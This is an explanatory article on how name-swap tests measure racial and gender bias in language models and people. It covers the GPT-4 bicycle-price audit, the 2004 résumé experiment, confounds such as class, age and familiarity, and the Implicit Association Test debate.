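# Name-based tests of bias in language models: separating race and gender effects from name frequency, sentiment and other associations

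## How a name-swap test is meant to reveal bias

A name-swap test gives a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) the same text under different personal names and compares the outputs. To look for racial or gender bias, researchers choose names that people strongly associate with one demographic group. If the output changes with the name, they take this as a sign that the model responds to the group. They have applied the method to hiring, lending, medicine and everyday advice. But names differ in more than race and gender, so a difference in output can have other causes.

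Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for advice on buying a bicycle, including an opening offer in dollars. The request gave no details about the bicycle, and only the seller's name changed, for example from Jamal Washington to Logan Becker. They tested 40 names, sending the request 100 times for each. The suggested offer averaged $74 for names associated with Black Americans and $154 for names associated with white Americans. This $80 difference is a group gap, which is the difference in average output between two name groups. A name group is a set of names chosen to signal one demographic group.

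The racial gap varies with gender and with what else the prompt contains. The average was $226 for white men's names, $86 for Black men's, $81 for white women's and $61 for Black women's, so the gap was $140 among men and only $20 among women. When the researchers added the make, model and year of the bicycle, the two overall averages were $338 and $342. When they also added a book value of $500, both were $394.

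One reason to use names is that a model may respond differently when a prompt states race outright. Salinas and colleagues note that when a prompt states the seller's race, GPT-4 often refuses to answer or gives an answer that ignores the rest of the prompt. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, make a similar point about medical prompts. Developers train models to handle race and sex carefully, so an explicit label may trigger a guarded response that a name would not. Names also appear in real use, including in medical notes, job applications and the information a chatbot stores about its user. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* reports a test across 66 tasks and six models, with the caveat that not every user shares a name and that other information about the user probably matters.

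### The résumé experiment

The design is older than language models. Economists had long sent pairs of trained actors, one from a minority and one white, to apply for the same jobs. They matched the two on height, dress and manner of speaking, but critics objected that no two people match in everything an employer might notice. The actors also knew the purpose of the study and could unintentionally behave in ways that produced the expected result. A correspondence audit avoids both problems by replacing the actors with fictitious written applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

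The best-known name-swap test is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002, for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. For most ads they picked two stronger and two weaker résumés that fitted the job. They randomly gave Black-sounding names to one stronger and one weaker résumé, and white-sounding names to the other two. They sent 4,870 résumés, half under each kind of name, and counted how many brought a call or e-mail inviting the applicant to an interview.

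Résumés with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with Black-sounding names, a ratio of 1.50. The researchers estimated that a white name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience would. A better résumé also helped applicants with white names more, raising their callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent. The rise for applicants with Black names, from 6.2 to 6.7 percent, was not statistically significant.

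Because names were assigned to résumés at random, the two sets of résumés were alike on average in schooling, experience and address, so only the names can explain the gap. This establishes an effect of names, though not necessarily of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan call their effects racial for ease of exposition, but add in a footnote that, technically, they measured the effect of how racially distinctive a name sounds.

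### What a language model does with a name

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It splits text into tokens, each of which may be a whole word or a fragment of one. An and Rudinger (2023) point out in *Nichelle and Nancy* that "Nancy" is a single token for the early model BERT but two tokens, "N" and "ancy", for GPT-2. The model chooses a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the choice usually involves some randomness, the same prompt can produce different answers.

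The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts an enormous body of text, called the training corpus, well. What a model learns about the name Jamal therefore comes largely from the passages that contain the name. How often a name appears in the corpus is its corpus frequency, which varies enormously between names.

In the Stanford HAI interview *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), Nyarko, one of the three researchers behind the bicycle test, describes how training text could affect the prices a model gives. Suppose the text includes classified ads in which cars sold by people with Black-sounding names have lower prices, partly because those sellers more often live in poorer areas. A model trained on the ads would then assign a higher probability to lower numbers after such a name, without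 anything like an employer's intention to discriminate.

A language model is in some ways a better experimental subject than an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under four names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different résumés and rely on random assignment to even them out. A model usually starts afresh with each request, so a tester can send it exactly the same text under every name, as often as the budget allows. But for a model, names also differ in ways that a human recruiter would never encounter, such as corpus frequency and number of tokens.

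### From a group gap to bias

If only the name changes and the average output changes by more than chance would explain, the name caused the change. To conclude that the model treats people differently by race or gender, a tester needs four more premises. These premises refer to the target attribute, which is the characteristic whose effect the test is meant to measure.

1. The model reads the target attribute from the name.
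2. The name groups differ in nothing else that moves the output.
3. The measuring procedure creates no gap of its own.
4. The few names used stand for the whole group.

Some simple algebra helps to see what each premise does. Assume, as a simplification, that effects add up. The gap G, the Black average minus the white average, is then

G = b(p₁ − p₂) + c(x₁ − x₂) + m + e

Here b is the change in output when the model infers that the person is Black, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of Black-associated and white-associated names that lead it to infer this. The second term covers another property of names, such as rarity, where c is the effect of a name being rare and x₁ and x₂ are the shares of rare names in the two groups. The term m is the difference added by the procedure itself, and e is the difference due to chance.

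Suppose the model offers $50 less for the bicycle when it infers that the seller is Black, and it infers this from 30 percent of the Black-associated names and none of the others. This lowers the average offer for the Black-associated names by $15. Suppose it also offers $20 less for rare names, which make up 80 percent of the Black-associated list and 10 percent of the other. This adds $14 to the difference between the lists, so the tester measures a gap of $29. That is well below the model's $50 response to race, and almost half of it comes from name rarity. If the model offered $20 more for rare names instead, the two effects would nearly cancel, and the test would show a gap of only $1.

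Testers can check whether a model infers race from a name at all. Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the equivalent check on people. They took names from Massachusetts birth records that were far more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked 30 people in Chicago what race they associated with each. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively Black in the records, but many respondents did not identify them as Black names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped both. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critique of the use of names in language research, adds that the names Black and white American parents choose overlap, and that infrequent names may be uninformative.

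Models seem to be worse at inferring race from names than the people in Chicago were. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to classify a user as Black, White or Unknown. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 99.3 percent of the time. When the prompt gave only a Black-associated first name, it did so in 8.6 to 35.6 percent of cases, depending on the source of the names. The researchers acknowledge that a model's reply to a direct question is imperfect evidence of what shapes its other answers, but the inference does seem to matter. Across all the cues they tried, GPT-5.2's salary recommendations differed by $1,239 between users it inferred to be Black and users it inferred to be white. Between users whose cues were meant to signal Black and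 those whose cues were meant to signal white, the difference was a statistically insignificant $238. A small gap between groups in a name-swap test may therefore mean either that race makes little difference to the model or that the names conveyed little about race.

Most of the literature on this subject concerns the second premise. A confound is a property other than the target attribute that differs between the name groups and affects the model's output. Suppose a tester compares Emily and Greg with Lakisha and Jamal, and the model gives the second pair lower scores only because those names are rarer in its training data. The test will show a racial gap even though race had no effect on the scores. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, give some reason to take this possibility seriously. They collected 300,000 responses from six models that chose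 between pairs of first names to fill a blank in a sentence. A name's popularity had its own effect, smaller than those of gender and age but larger than that of race. The social class that a name suggests can also be a confound. Bertrand and Mullainathan examined both social background and familiarity and concluded that neither explained the gap they found.

A gap produced by a confound is spurious as evidence about race, but it may still be a real disadvantage. If a model makes lower offers to people with rare names, and Black sellers have rare names more often, then Black sellers lose money whatever the mechanism. Salinas and colleagues accordingly say that their audit identifies the effect of names, and that its results bear on disparate impact, the legal term for rules that are neutral on their face but fall harder on one group. The mechanism matters mostly for choosing a fix, since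 one aimed at race may not change how the model treats rare names.

The test procedure can also create a misleading gap. If a tester always lists the white applicant first and the model favors whoever comes first, the gap comes from the order of the list. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe a less obvious problem. In one check on job applications, they reworded their instructions to five models and seemed to find a gap of −0.32 against Black names. But the Black and white names were on different applications, and the ones under Black names were weaker from the start, averaging 2.96 against 3.39. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the gap shrank to −0.01. The form of the question also affects the result. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten ways of measuring bias on ten models and found that models tend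 to favor women when forced to choose, but tend to reproduce male stereotypes when writing freely.

The callback rates for individual names in the résumé experiment show why a test should use many names for each group. Emily got 7.9 percent and Ebony 9.6, so a study with only those two names would have found that employers preferred the Black applicant. Aisha got 2.2 percent and Kristen 13.1, so a study with only those two would have found a sixfold gap in favor of the white applicant. Bertrand and Mullainathan warn that chance alone could produce such variation, since each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of decisions by AI agents, uses five names per group and recomputes its results with each name left out in turn, though its Black and white first names still come from the tradition of the 2004 experiment. The bicycle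 test used twenty first names for each race but only one surname, Washington for every Black seller and Becker for every white seller. Averaging over first names doesn't remove any effect specific to "Washington". This problem doesn't affect the gap between men and women of the same race, because they share a surname.

Using more names of the same kind will not completely solve this problem, because distinctive names are unusual by design. The Black women's names in the résumé experiment accounted for 7.1 percent of births in their group, and the Black men's names for 3.1 percent. The experimenters considered this a fairly large segment but acknowledged that their results do not represent the average African-American, who may not have such a name.

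Testers need to treat chance and confounds separately because the remedies differ. Models change their answers to identical prompts, even at settings that are supposed to prevent it. Young and Matthews cite a clinical system that chose a different action in 8.7 percent of pairs of identical runs. The averages of any two batches of answers will therefore differ a little. This gap shrinks toward zero as the tester collects more answers, but a gap caused by a confound settles at a steady value, and a larger sample only makes the tester more confident of it. In the bicycle test, the 95 percent interval was $71 to $77 for Black names and $147 to $161 for white names, so randomness in GPT-4's answers cannot explain the gap, though the surnames still could.

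### When the right answer depends on the name

The four premises concern what caused a gap. Calling the gap bias requires one more assumption, that the output should have been the same under every name. An and Rudinger call this invariance under name substitution and acknowledge that it holds only for some tasks. For example, the correct answer to "What year was Adam Smith born?" is 1723, but if the name is changed to Bessie Smith, it is 1894. The names in that question identify particular people, whereas the exercises An and Rudinger used describe everyday situations with interchangeable characters, so the best answer almost never depends on the names.

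Tonneau and colleagues chose prompts for which a person's name should not change the answer. Their salary questions supply factors that could legitimately affect pay, namely the job title, type of company, city, degree and years of experience. Their legal questions ask, for example, whether an employer in New Hampshire is breaking the law by not paying overtime, which is true or false whatever the person's name.

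The bicycle prompt is harder to classify. It contains no information apart from the name, and if sellers with some names ask for less, a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would use the name. Many people would say that nobody should be offered less for a bicycle because of their name, but that is a judgment about fairness that cannot be derived from the data. Nyarko raises a more awkward case in the Stanford HAI interview, that of a chatbot that gives more cautious investment advice to users with Black-sounding names. Such users have less money on average, and people with less money should generally invest more cautiously, so the advice might leave them more satisfied in the long run. He thinks a company that wants to use names as a stand-in for wealth should at least do so deliberately.

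## Class, age and familiarity: what else a name signals

People who infer someone's race from a name usually infer other things too. An employer who reads "DaQuan" on an application may guess that the applicant is Black, but also how old he is and how much money his parents had. A name-swap test needs the reader to infer race, which is the first premise of the previous section. The second premise is doubtful if the other guesses differ between the name groups and affect the output.

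Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this problem in surveys that describe an imaginary situation, vary one detail at random and compare the answers. Two versions of a survey have information equivalence if respondents who read them hold the same beliefs about everything in the background. In symbols,

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

where Z is the version a respondent reads and B is what the respondent then believes about background features. For a name-swap test, this means that names in different groups must signal the same things apart from the target attribute. In the equation for the group gap, x₁ then equals x₂ for every property that a name can suggest, so these properties add nothing to the gap.

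Random assignment makes the people who read each version alike beforehand, but it doesn't guarantee information equivalence, because the versions can still lead them to different beliefs. In the main example, Dafoe and colleagues told 3,080 Americans about a country that was building nuclear weapons, and varied whether it was a democracy. Respondents who read that it was a democracy were also more likely to think it was rich, mostly white and allied with the United States. When the survey gave no other details about the country, beliefs differed on all ten background features the researchers asked about. They attribute this to people knowing roughly which features go together in the real world and adjusting their beliefs to match. If that is right, almost any name that signals race will also signal class in a country where race and income are correlated.

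### What people infer from names

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal*, found 89 audits since 1970 that used names to signal race. Only 17.5 percent had tested how people perceived the names. More than a third had reused names from the 2004 résumé experiment or from a list published in 2005.

Gaddis then tested which race people associate with different names, using New York State birth records for 1994 to 2012, which give the race and education of the mothers who chose each name. The test used 80 Black, 80 white and 40 Hispanic names. With a couple of exceptions, the Black names were ones chosen mostly by Black mothers. In an online survey, 7,881 Americans each saw 20 of the names and typed the race they associated with each one. Some saw only first names, and others also saw surnames.

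Respondents recognized the Black names about three quarters of the time, but the rate depended heavily on the mothers' education. They answered "black" 91.8 percent of the time for the quarter of Black names whose mothers had the least education, compared with 59.5 percent for the quarter whose mothers had the most. Mothers' education can differ widely even between names with the same share of Black mothers. About 92 percent of children called DaQuan or Jabari had Black mothers under either name, but only 12.8 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8 percent for Jabari. In a regression that held the share of Black mothers constant, the odds that a respondent recognized a name as Black were still 2.8 times as high for the least-educated quarter as for the middle half, so the gap isn't just due to less educated mothers choosing more exclusively Black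 names.

Surnames also affected perceived race. Respondents recognized the Black first names as Black 75.0 percent of the time without a surname, 82.5 percent with a typically Black surname such as Washington, and 66.5 percent with a typically white one such as Becker.

These results mean that satisfying the first premise makes the second harder to satisfy. A tester could keep only the names that people reliably recognize as Black, such as DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal, which more than 95 percent of respondents recognized when they came with a Black surname. But names selected this way will mostly be from less educated families. Respondents recognized white names, by contrast, more often when the names were from better-educated families. Strengthening the race signal on both lists therefore tends to widen the difference in class between them.

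Gaddis asked people only about race. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, also asked about education, income and class, in five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 combinations of first name and surname. On average, respondents guessed that people with white and Asian names had the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then people with Hispanic names. In the largest survey, they placed white names between middle and upper class, and Black names between middle and lower or working class. Class ratings varied a good deal among names of the same race, but the distributions for white and Black names barely overlapped.

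The researchers prompted the guesses in these surveys, whereas a recruiter who skims a résumé may never think about what class a name suggests. Three of the surveys also asked about race before income and education, which could have encouraged respondents to think in racial terms. Crabtree and colleagues raise both concerns. They answer the one about question order by noting that the largest survey asked only about class and found a similar pattern. The concern about prompting is harder to answer with a survey, and needs evidence on how people treat the names.

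### Does class explain the résumé gap?

Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were responding to class. Simonsohn (2015), in *How to Study Discrimination (or Anything) With Names; If You Must*, was not persuaded, because the measures of class were very noisy and the samples small. With only nine names in each group, an effect of class could easily have gone unnoticed. Crabtree and colleagues add that demographic records, which Bertrand and Mullainathan relied on for this point, may not accurately reflect what people believe about a name, since Americans have a poor grasp of economic conditions.

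Gaddis's findings suggest that even a clear relationship between family education and callbacks would have been hard to interpret. If Black applicants whose names come from better-educated families had received more callbacks, employers might have been responding to class, or they might not have realized that these applicants were Black.

Simonsohn also looked at a later audit, in which Deming and colleagues sent out 10,484 résumés to measure the value of degrees from for-profit colleges and also varied the applicants' names. The overall callback rate was 8.2 percent, almost the same as in the 2004 audit. White names had an advantage of 3 percentage points in the 2004 audit, but in the later one they had a disadvantage of 0.4 points compared with Black and Hispanic names combined. The confidence interval ran from a disadvantage of 1.3 points to an advantage of 0.5, so the later audit was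 large enough to rule out a gap close to the original one.

*Greg vs. Jamal* (Simonsohn, 2016) proposes as an explanation that the new Black names, such as Malik, Darius and Andre, did not suggest low status as Rasheed, Leroy and Jamal did. Simonsohn asked 202 people to compare one old and one new name, and found a larger difference in perceived status than expected. Another 201 people guessed the race of some of the names. They were somewhat less likely to see the new names as Black than the old ones, but still far more likely to see them as Black than the control names, so a weaker race signal alone probably wouldn't have removed the whole gap.

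This is suggestive, but because of a programming error in the second audit, Deming and colleagues could not tell the Black résumés from the Hispanic ones. Employers might have treated Black applicants as badly as before while favoring Hispanic applicants by enough to hide it. The result also varied by type of job. White men did significantly worse where employers required no degree, but for jobs that required one, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original gap. Simonsohn calls the class explanation tentative and says the 2004 result fits discrimination by race and by class equally well.

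It would help to measure perceptions and treatment for the same names. Landgrave and Weller (2022) did this in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence*. In October 2018, 4,460 American state legislators each received an e-mail in which a student asked for help registering to vote, signed with one of four white, four Black or four Hispanic men's names. The following month, about 65 online respondents rated each name. The ratings differed even between names of the same race. For example, 20 percent thought Tyreke Brown was working class, while 45 percent thought Jamal Gaines was.

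Landgrave and Weller found that legislators' reply rate fell by about 2.9 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of raters who saw a name as low in status, and the relationship was similar within each racial group. The share of raters who saw a name as Black had no statistically significant relationship with replies, whether or not the analysis took class into account.

Twelve names are not many for this purpose. The thousands of e-mails give a fairly precise reply rate for each name, but any other difference between the names Jamal Gaines and Tyreke Brown could also explain the gap in their reply rates. The raters also were not legislators, who had been unwilling to answer questions about race. On the other side, Butler and Homola's *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* combined an audit that used many names with detailed public records, and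 Crabtree and colleagues cite it as evidence that class signals do not influence the subjects of such experiments. It seems clear that Americans associate Black names with lower class when researchers ask them, but how much this affects what they do is still unsettled.

### Age, birthplace and familiarity

Tests for gender bias face a similar problem with age. Simonsohn cites a well-known experiment in which an applicant called Jennifer received a lower offer than one called John. Jennifer was the most popular name for American baby girls from 1970 to 1984, while John has been among the top 30 boys' names for 120 years. When Simonsohn wrote in 2015, the name Jennifer therefore suggested a woman in her late thirties or early forties, while John suggested no particular age.

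Moss-Racusin, who led the experiment, replied with her co-authors that earlier raters had found the two names equal in warmth, competence, likeability and intelligence. The raters had not been asked about age, but the application materials presented both applicants as recent graduates from the same year. This seems a reasonable defense of that experiment.

It does not carry over to prompts that give little more than a name, such as the bicycle test. Age matters for language models too. In the word-choice experiment by Bhetwal and colleagues, the age that a name suggests had a larger effect than race did.

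Hispanic names can also suggest that a person was born abroad. Between 52 and 65 percent of Landgrave and Weller's raters thought the Hispanic names belonged to natural-born citizens, compared with 78 to 91 percent for the white and Black names. The researchers had tried to limit this effect by pairing Hispanic surnames with English first names. Raters were more likely to see a Jose Garcia as a noncitizen than a Joe Garcia.

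A less familiar name is not always harder to pronounce. In a small survey for *AgentFairBench*, ten volunteers rated the benchmark's 30 names on five-point scales. They found the Black names less familiar than the white ones (3.01 against 3.95) but slightly easier to pronounce (4.89 against 4.60). The Black names also had the most syllables, so a tester who judged difficulty by length would have wrongly concluded that they were harder to pronounce than the white ones.

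### What models infer from names

Four language models rated the same 30 names for perceived race, gender, status and familiarity. All four identified the intended race every time, as did the volunteers, but the models disagreed widely about class. One model rated Black names as lower in status 93 percent of the time, the volunteers did so 56 percent of the time, and Qwen, an open-weight model, never did. Neither the models nor the volunteers ever rated a white name as lower in status.

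The human figure comes from ten people whom the researchers recruited themselves, so it is only a rough benchmark. The spread between the models is more informative because it means that a list of names can satisfy information equivalence for one model and badly violate it for another. Surveying people cannot establish which is true of a given model.

The perfect scores on race also result from the choice of names. The list pairs distinctive first names with matching surnames, as in Jamal Washington and Lakisha Washington. Most people's names indicate race less clearly. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted*, gave three models the names of North Carolina voters, who state their own race when they register. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, assigned a race to only 50.5 percent of the voters and was correct for 89.3 percent of those. For the rest, it mostly refused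 or answered "Unknown". It correctly identified only 16.8 percent of Black voters and left 75.0 percent without a label. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 90.7 percent of all voters, with 78.6 percent accuracy.

How often Haiku answered depended on how much of the name it received and how the request was worded. It labeled 53.8 percent of voters from their full names but only 9.9 percent from first names alone. Adding the voter's county, which should make the task easier, lowered the share to 31.1 percent, and one wording of the request led to refusals for 99 percent of names. Refusals are therefore weak evidence of whether a name affects the model's other answers, and a model that declines to state a person's race may still give advice that varies with the name.

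The voter study also shows how a check on the first premise can create a confound. In the full sample, white voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. Among the voters Haiku labeled, the gap by self-reported race was about 8.7 years, largely because the Black voters it marked "Unknown" were older than average. A tester who kept only the names Haiku could classify would therefore get lists that differ more in age than the underlying groups do.

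### When is class a confound?

So far, class has appeared as a nuisance that gets in the way of measuring a response to race. Many researchers would object that class is part of how racial discrimination works. To see what they disagree about, it helps to separate three routes by which a name can affect a model's output:

- The model infers race from the name, and race affects the output.
- The model infers race from the name, infers class from race, and class affects the output.
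- The model infers class from the name itself, whatever race it infers, and class affects the output.

The total effect of inferred race is the change in output when the model infers a different race and its guess about class changes accordingly. This effect combines the first two routes. The direct effect is the change in output when the model infers a different race but its guess about class stays the same, so it includes only the first route. Neither effect includes the third route. If a model treats DaQuan worse than Jabari because it associates the name DaQuan with poverty, it is responding to something other than race. Everyone would count that as a confound, but the second route is disputed.

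One argument for holding class fixed is that many poor people are not Black. Simonsohn points out that comparing Jamal with Greg cannot distinguish an employer who dislikes Black applicants from one who dislikes poor applicants. Comparing Jamal with a white name that suggests low status, such as Billy Bob, would come closer to separating the two.

A common way to hold class fixed is to state it. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) shows how researchers can estimate a direct effect by giving or withholding information about a factor that lies between the cause and the outcome. But a stated detail often fixes less than the researcher hopes. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an experiment on support for welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. When they added an assessment of the applicant as a worker, respondents' beliefs about work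 history and criminal convictions became more similar for the two groups of names. Their beliefs about whether the applicant had grown up poor and would soon have another child still differed by name.

Crabtree and colleagues found something similar when they told respondents how much education a person had. Respondents still assigned Black names to a lower class than white names when both people had a high school degree or when both had a degree from a state university. An Ivy League degree made the difference much smaller but did not eliminate it.

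### The case against holding class fixed

When Simonsohn sent Mullainathan a draft of the criticism, Mullainathan replied that it is not clear one should control for status in a study of race, because the two go together in real life. Crabtree and colleagues describe this as the view that the class signal is "a feature, not a bug". If employers turn away Black applicants partly because they assume that Black people are poor, then a test that removes this assumption misses part of the discrimination it was supposed to measure. Statisticians call the error of controlling for something that the cause has changed post-treatment bias.

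A more radical version of the argument is that race may not be separable from class at all. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose treating race as a collection of elements, such as skin color, names, neighborhood and class, instead of a single unchangeable trait. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what effect race has once every element has been removed. The idea has some historical support. *The Social and Statistical Construction of Race* reports that among people with the same light brown skin, those who were wealthier or could read were more likely to be recorded as White or Mulatto in the 1870 US census. Gaddis's respondents showed a similar tendency when they failed to recognize the names of children with educated Black mothers as Black. If people use class to decide what race someone is, then class is not simply a consequence of race that a researcher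 can hold fixed.

The bundle view still allows a tester to hold class fixed. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, a set of lecture slides (Wasow and Sen, 2025), recommends finding an element of race that is relevant to the question and that an experimenter can change. A tester could do this by varying names while keeping class the same, and should then describe the result as the effect of one element of race.

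The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann goes further and rejects this kind of test. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, recounts her example of a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else must step off the sidewalk to let them pass. An anthropologist who measured the effect of capes on walking would miss that people step aside for Royals and that the cape only shows who is one. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is likewise a position in a social order, and that experiments that change one isolated trait reduce race to something superficial. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) similarly criticizes studies that define discrimination as whatever effect race has beyond existing inequalities in housing, education and health, arguing that this definition only appears to turn questions about the nature of race into questions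 that data can answer.

Weinberger agrees that putting a cape on a commoner cannot show why Royals have their privileges or whether the arrangement is unjust, but it is still a good way to find out whether people on this sidewalk treat Royals differently. The experiment works because the cape reliably signals status, just as a name on a résumé signals race. Weinberger also uses this point against the bundle view. Calling the name a part of race, rather than a signal of it, does not explain why the experimenter chose Jamal and Greg over any other two names.

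Some of this dispute is easier to avoid with language models. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) suggest studying perceived race instead of race itself, and a name-swap test does roughly that. The tester only needs to know what the model does when it infers one race or another, and doesn't have to imagine the same person living a whole life as a member of another race.

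Class differs from a qualification in a name-swap test. In a standard diagram that Weinberger discusses, race can affect hiring directly, through the employer's response to race, or indirectly, through qualifications, because earlier discrimination may have denied someone an education. Tests for discrimination by the employer hold qualifications fixed, which a name-swap test does by using the same text for every applicant. The applicants are fictitious and have no class beyond what the text states, so any class difference between Jamal and Greg is one the model has inferred from their names. Holding that inferred class fixed can help explain a gap in the results, but it does not correct for a real difference between the applicants.

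### Two models with the same gap

Suppose two models suggest starting salaries. Both correctly classify every name on the tester's lists by race, and both classify 60 percent of the Black names and 10 percent of the white names as lower class. Model A suggests $1,000 less for names it classifies as lower class, regardless of race. Model B suggests $500 less for names it classifies as Black, regardless of class. Both models suggest $500 less on average for the Black names than for the white names, so the name-swap test gives the same result for both.

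Only Model B is biased by race if bias means a direct effect. If bias means the total effect, the verdict on Model A depends on how it infers class. If it infers that applicants are poorer because it infers that they are Black, the whole $500 gap is an effect of inferred race, and Model A is as biased as Model B. If it associates particular names with poverty, none of the gap is an effect of inferred race.

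Two further tests can separate these possibilities. One uses names from better-educated families in both groups. The other keeps the original names but states each applicant's class. If both tests work perfectly, the gaps are as follows.

| How the model behaves | Original names | Names from better-educated families | Class stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, inferring class from race | $500 | $500 | $0 |
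| Model A, inferring class from the individual name | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| Model B, responding to race | $500 | $500 | $500 |

Neither test is likely to work perfectly. If Model B recognizes only 60 percent of the new Black names as Black, roughly the rate for Gaddis's respondents, its gap falls to $300, and the tester might wrongly attribute the $200 drop to class. Stating class can lead to the opposite mistake. If the tester states only a degree, and this halves the difference in inferred class, Model A still shows a $250 gap, which the tester might wrongly attribute to race. A tester therefore needs to check what race and class the model infers in each version of the test, as well as what it recommends.

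The choice between total and direct effects depends on the question. An employer who wants to know whether a model disadvantages Black applicants should care about the total effect, since an applicant who loses $500 because the model associated their name with poverty is still $500 worse off. A developer who wants to know what to change needs the direct effect as well, because stating each applicant's class would fix Model A but not help Model B.

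The choice of names matters even when a test measures the total effect of race, which includes the class that a model infers from race. Only 18.9 percent of the Black children in Gaddis's New York records had a name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did. If the names on a tester's list suggest more poverty than a typical Black applicant's name would, the extra part of the gap comes from the list and should not be counted as an effect of race.

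## Familiarity and word frequency in association tests

Familiarity can also be a confound, because people tend to like things more after seeing them often. If white names are more familiar than Black names, people might respond to them more warmly for that reason alone. Psychologists have debated this since the late 1990s in relation to the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people associate groups with pleasant and unpleasant words. Computer scientists later adapted the IAT to test software that learns from text. Word frequency can distort the scores on these tests too, though through a different mechanism.

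### How the Implicit Association Test works

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the test. A participant sits at a computer and sorts words with two keys, as fast as possible, in five steps:

1. The participant presses the left key for Black names, such as Latonya, and the right key for white names, such as Meredith.
2. The participant presses the left key for pleasant words, such as "lucky", and the right key for unpleasant ones, such as "poison".
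3. Names and words alternate. The left key is now for Black names and pleasant words, and the right key for white names and unpleasant words.
4. The participant sorts only names again, with the keys swapped.
5. Names and words alternate again, but now white names share the left key with pleasant words, and Black names share the right key with unpleasant words.

The IAT effect is the average response time in step 3 minus the average in step 5. A positive effect means the participant found it easier to group white names with pleasant words. Half the participants do the two combined tasks in the opposite order, because the order can affect the result. The effect is relative, so it cannot separate warmth toward one group from coldness toward the other.

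Greenwald and colleagues gave this test to 26 white students, who were on average 179 milliseconds slower when Black names shared a key with pleasant words than when white names did. On a questionnaire, 19 of the 26 rated Black people as favorably as white people or more favorably, but 18 of those 19 still showed a preference for white names on the IAT.

The researchers pointed out that the students almost certainly knew the white names better. Another of their experiments partly addressed this problem. Participants found it easier to group pleasant words with flowers than with insects, and with musical instruments than with weapons, even though the insect and weapon words are more common in English. Familiarity therefore cannot explain every IAT effect. But most people like flowers so much more than insects that a modest effect of familiarity would not have changed the outcome, so the experiment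 gives little idea of how much familiarity contributed to the result for race.

### Testing the familiarity explanation

Dasgupta, McGhee and colleagues (2000), in *Automatic Preference for White Americans*, tried to measure that contribution. They first tested how well 75 students, 35 of them white, knew eight white and eight Black names. The students had to tell the real names from invented ones such as Lesir and Nekar. They took 711 milliseconds on average and made errors 3 percent of the time when the real names were white, compared with 928 milliseconds and 18 percent when they were Black. The critics were therefore right that the white names were more familiar.

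The students then took two IATs, one with the same names and one with photographs of eight Black and eight white strangers, whose faces should have been equally unfamiliar. If the effect came only from familiarity with the names, it should have disappeared with the photographs. The effect was 140 milliseconds for names and 81 for faces, and both were statistically significant.

Dasgupta and colleagues also regressed each student's IAT effect for names on how much faster the student recognized white names than Black ones. The effect was larger for students who were relatively more familiar with the white names. For a student who recognized both equally fast, the regression predicted an effect of 92 milliseconds, which was still significantly above zero. The overall average was 140 milliseconds, so familiarity seems to have accounted for about a third of the effect.

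The estimate of 92 milliseconds is uncertain for two reasons. Based on the paper's test statistic, equal familiarity appears to lie about two standard deviations from the average student, so few students can have been close to it. Reaction times are also noisy, and noise in a predictor flattens the regression line, which here would make the estimate too high. The photographs avoid both problems, as well as the class associations of names. However, they showed smiling, well-dressed people, which the researchers thought might have reduced the effect.

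Dasgupta, Greenwald and Banaji (2003) report in *The First Ontological Challenge to the IAT* that Ottaway, Hayden and Oakes matched white, Black and Hispanic names on both frequency and rated familiarity, and that participants still favored the white names. In an IAT on political leaders, Americans even preferred obscure American presidents to well-known Russian ones.

Dasgupta and her co-authors also ran a study using name counts from the Internet and the 1990 US census. The preference for white names was larger when the Black and white names were equally common than when popular white names were compared with rare Black ones, the opposite of what the familiarity explanation predicts. However, reviewers had the study removed from the published paper. Matching names on frequency also means using different names, which may also differ in class or in how clearly they signal race.

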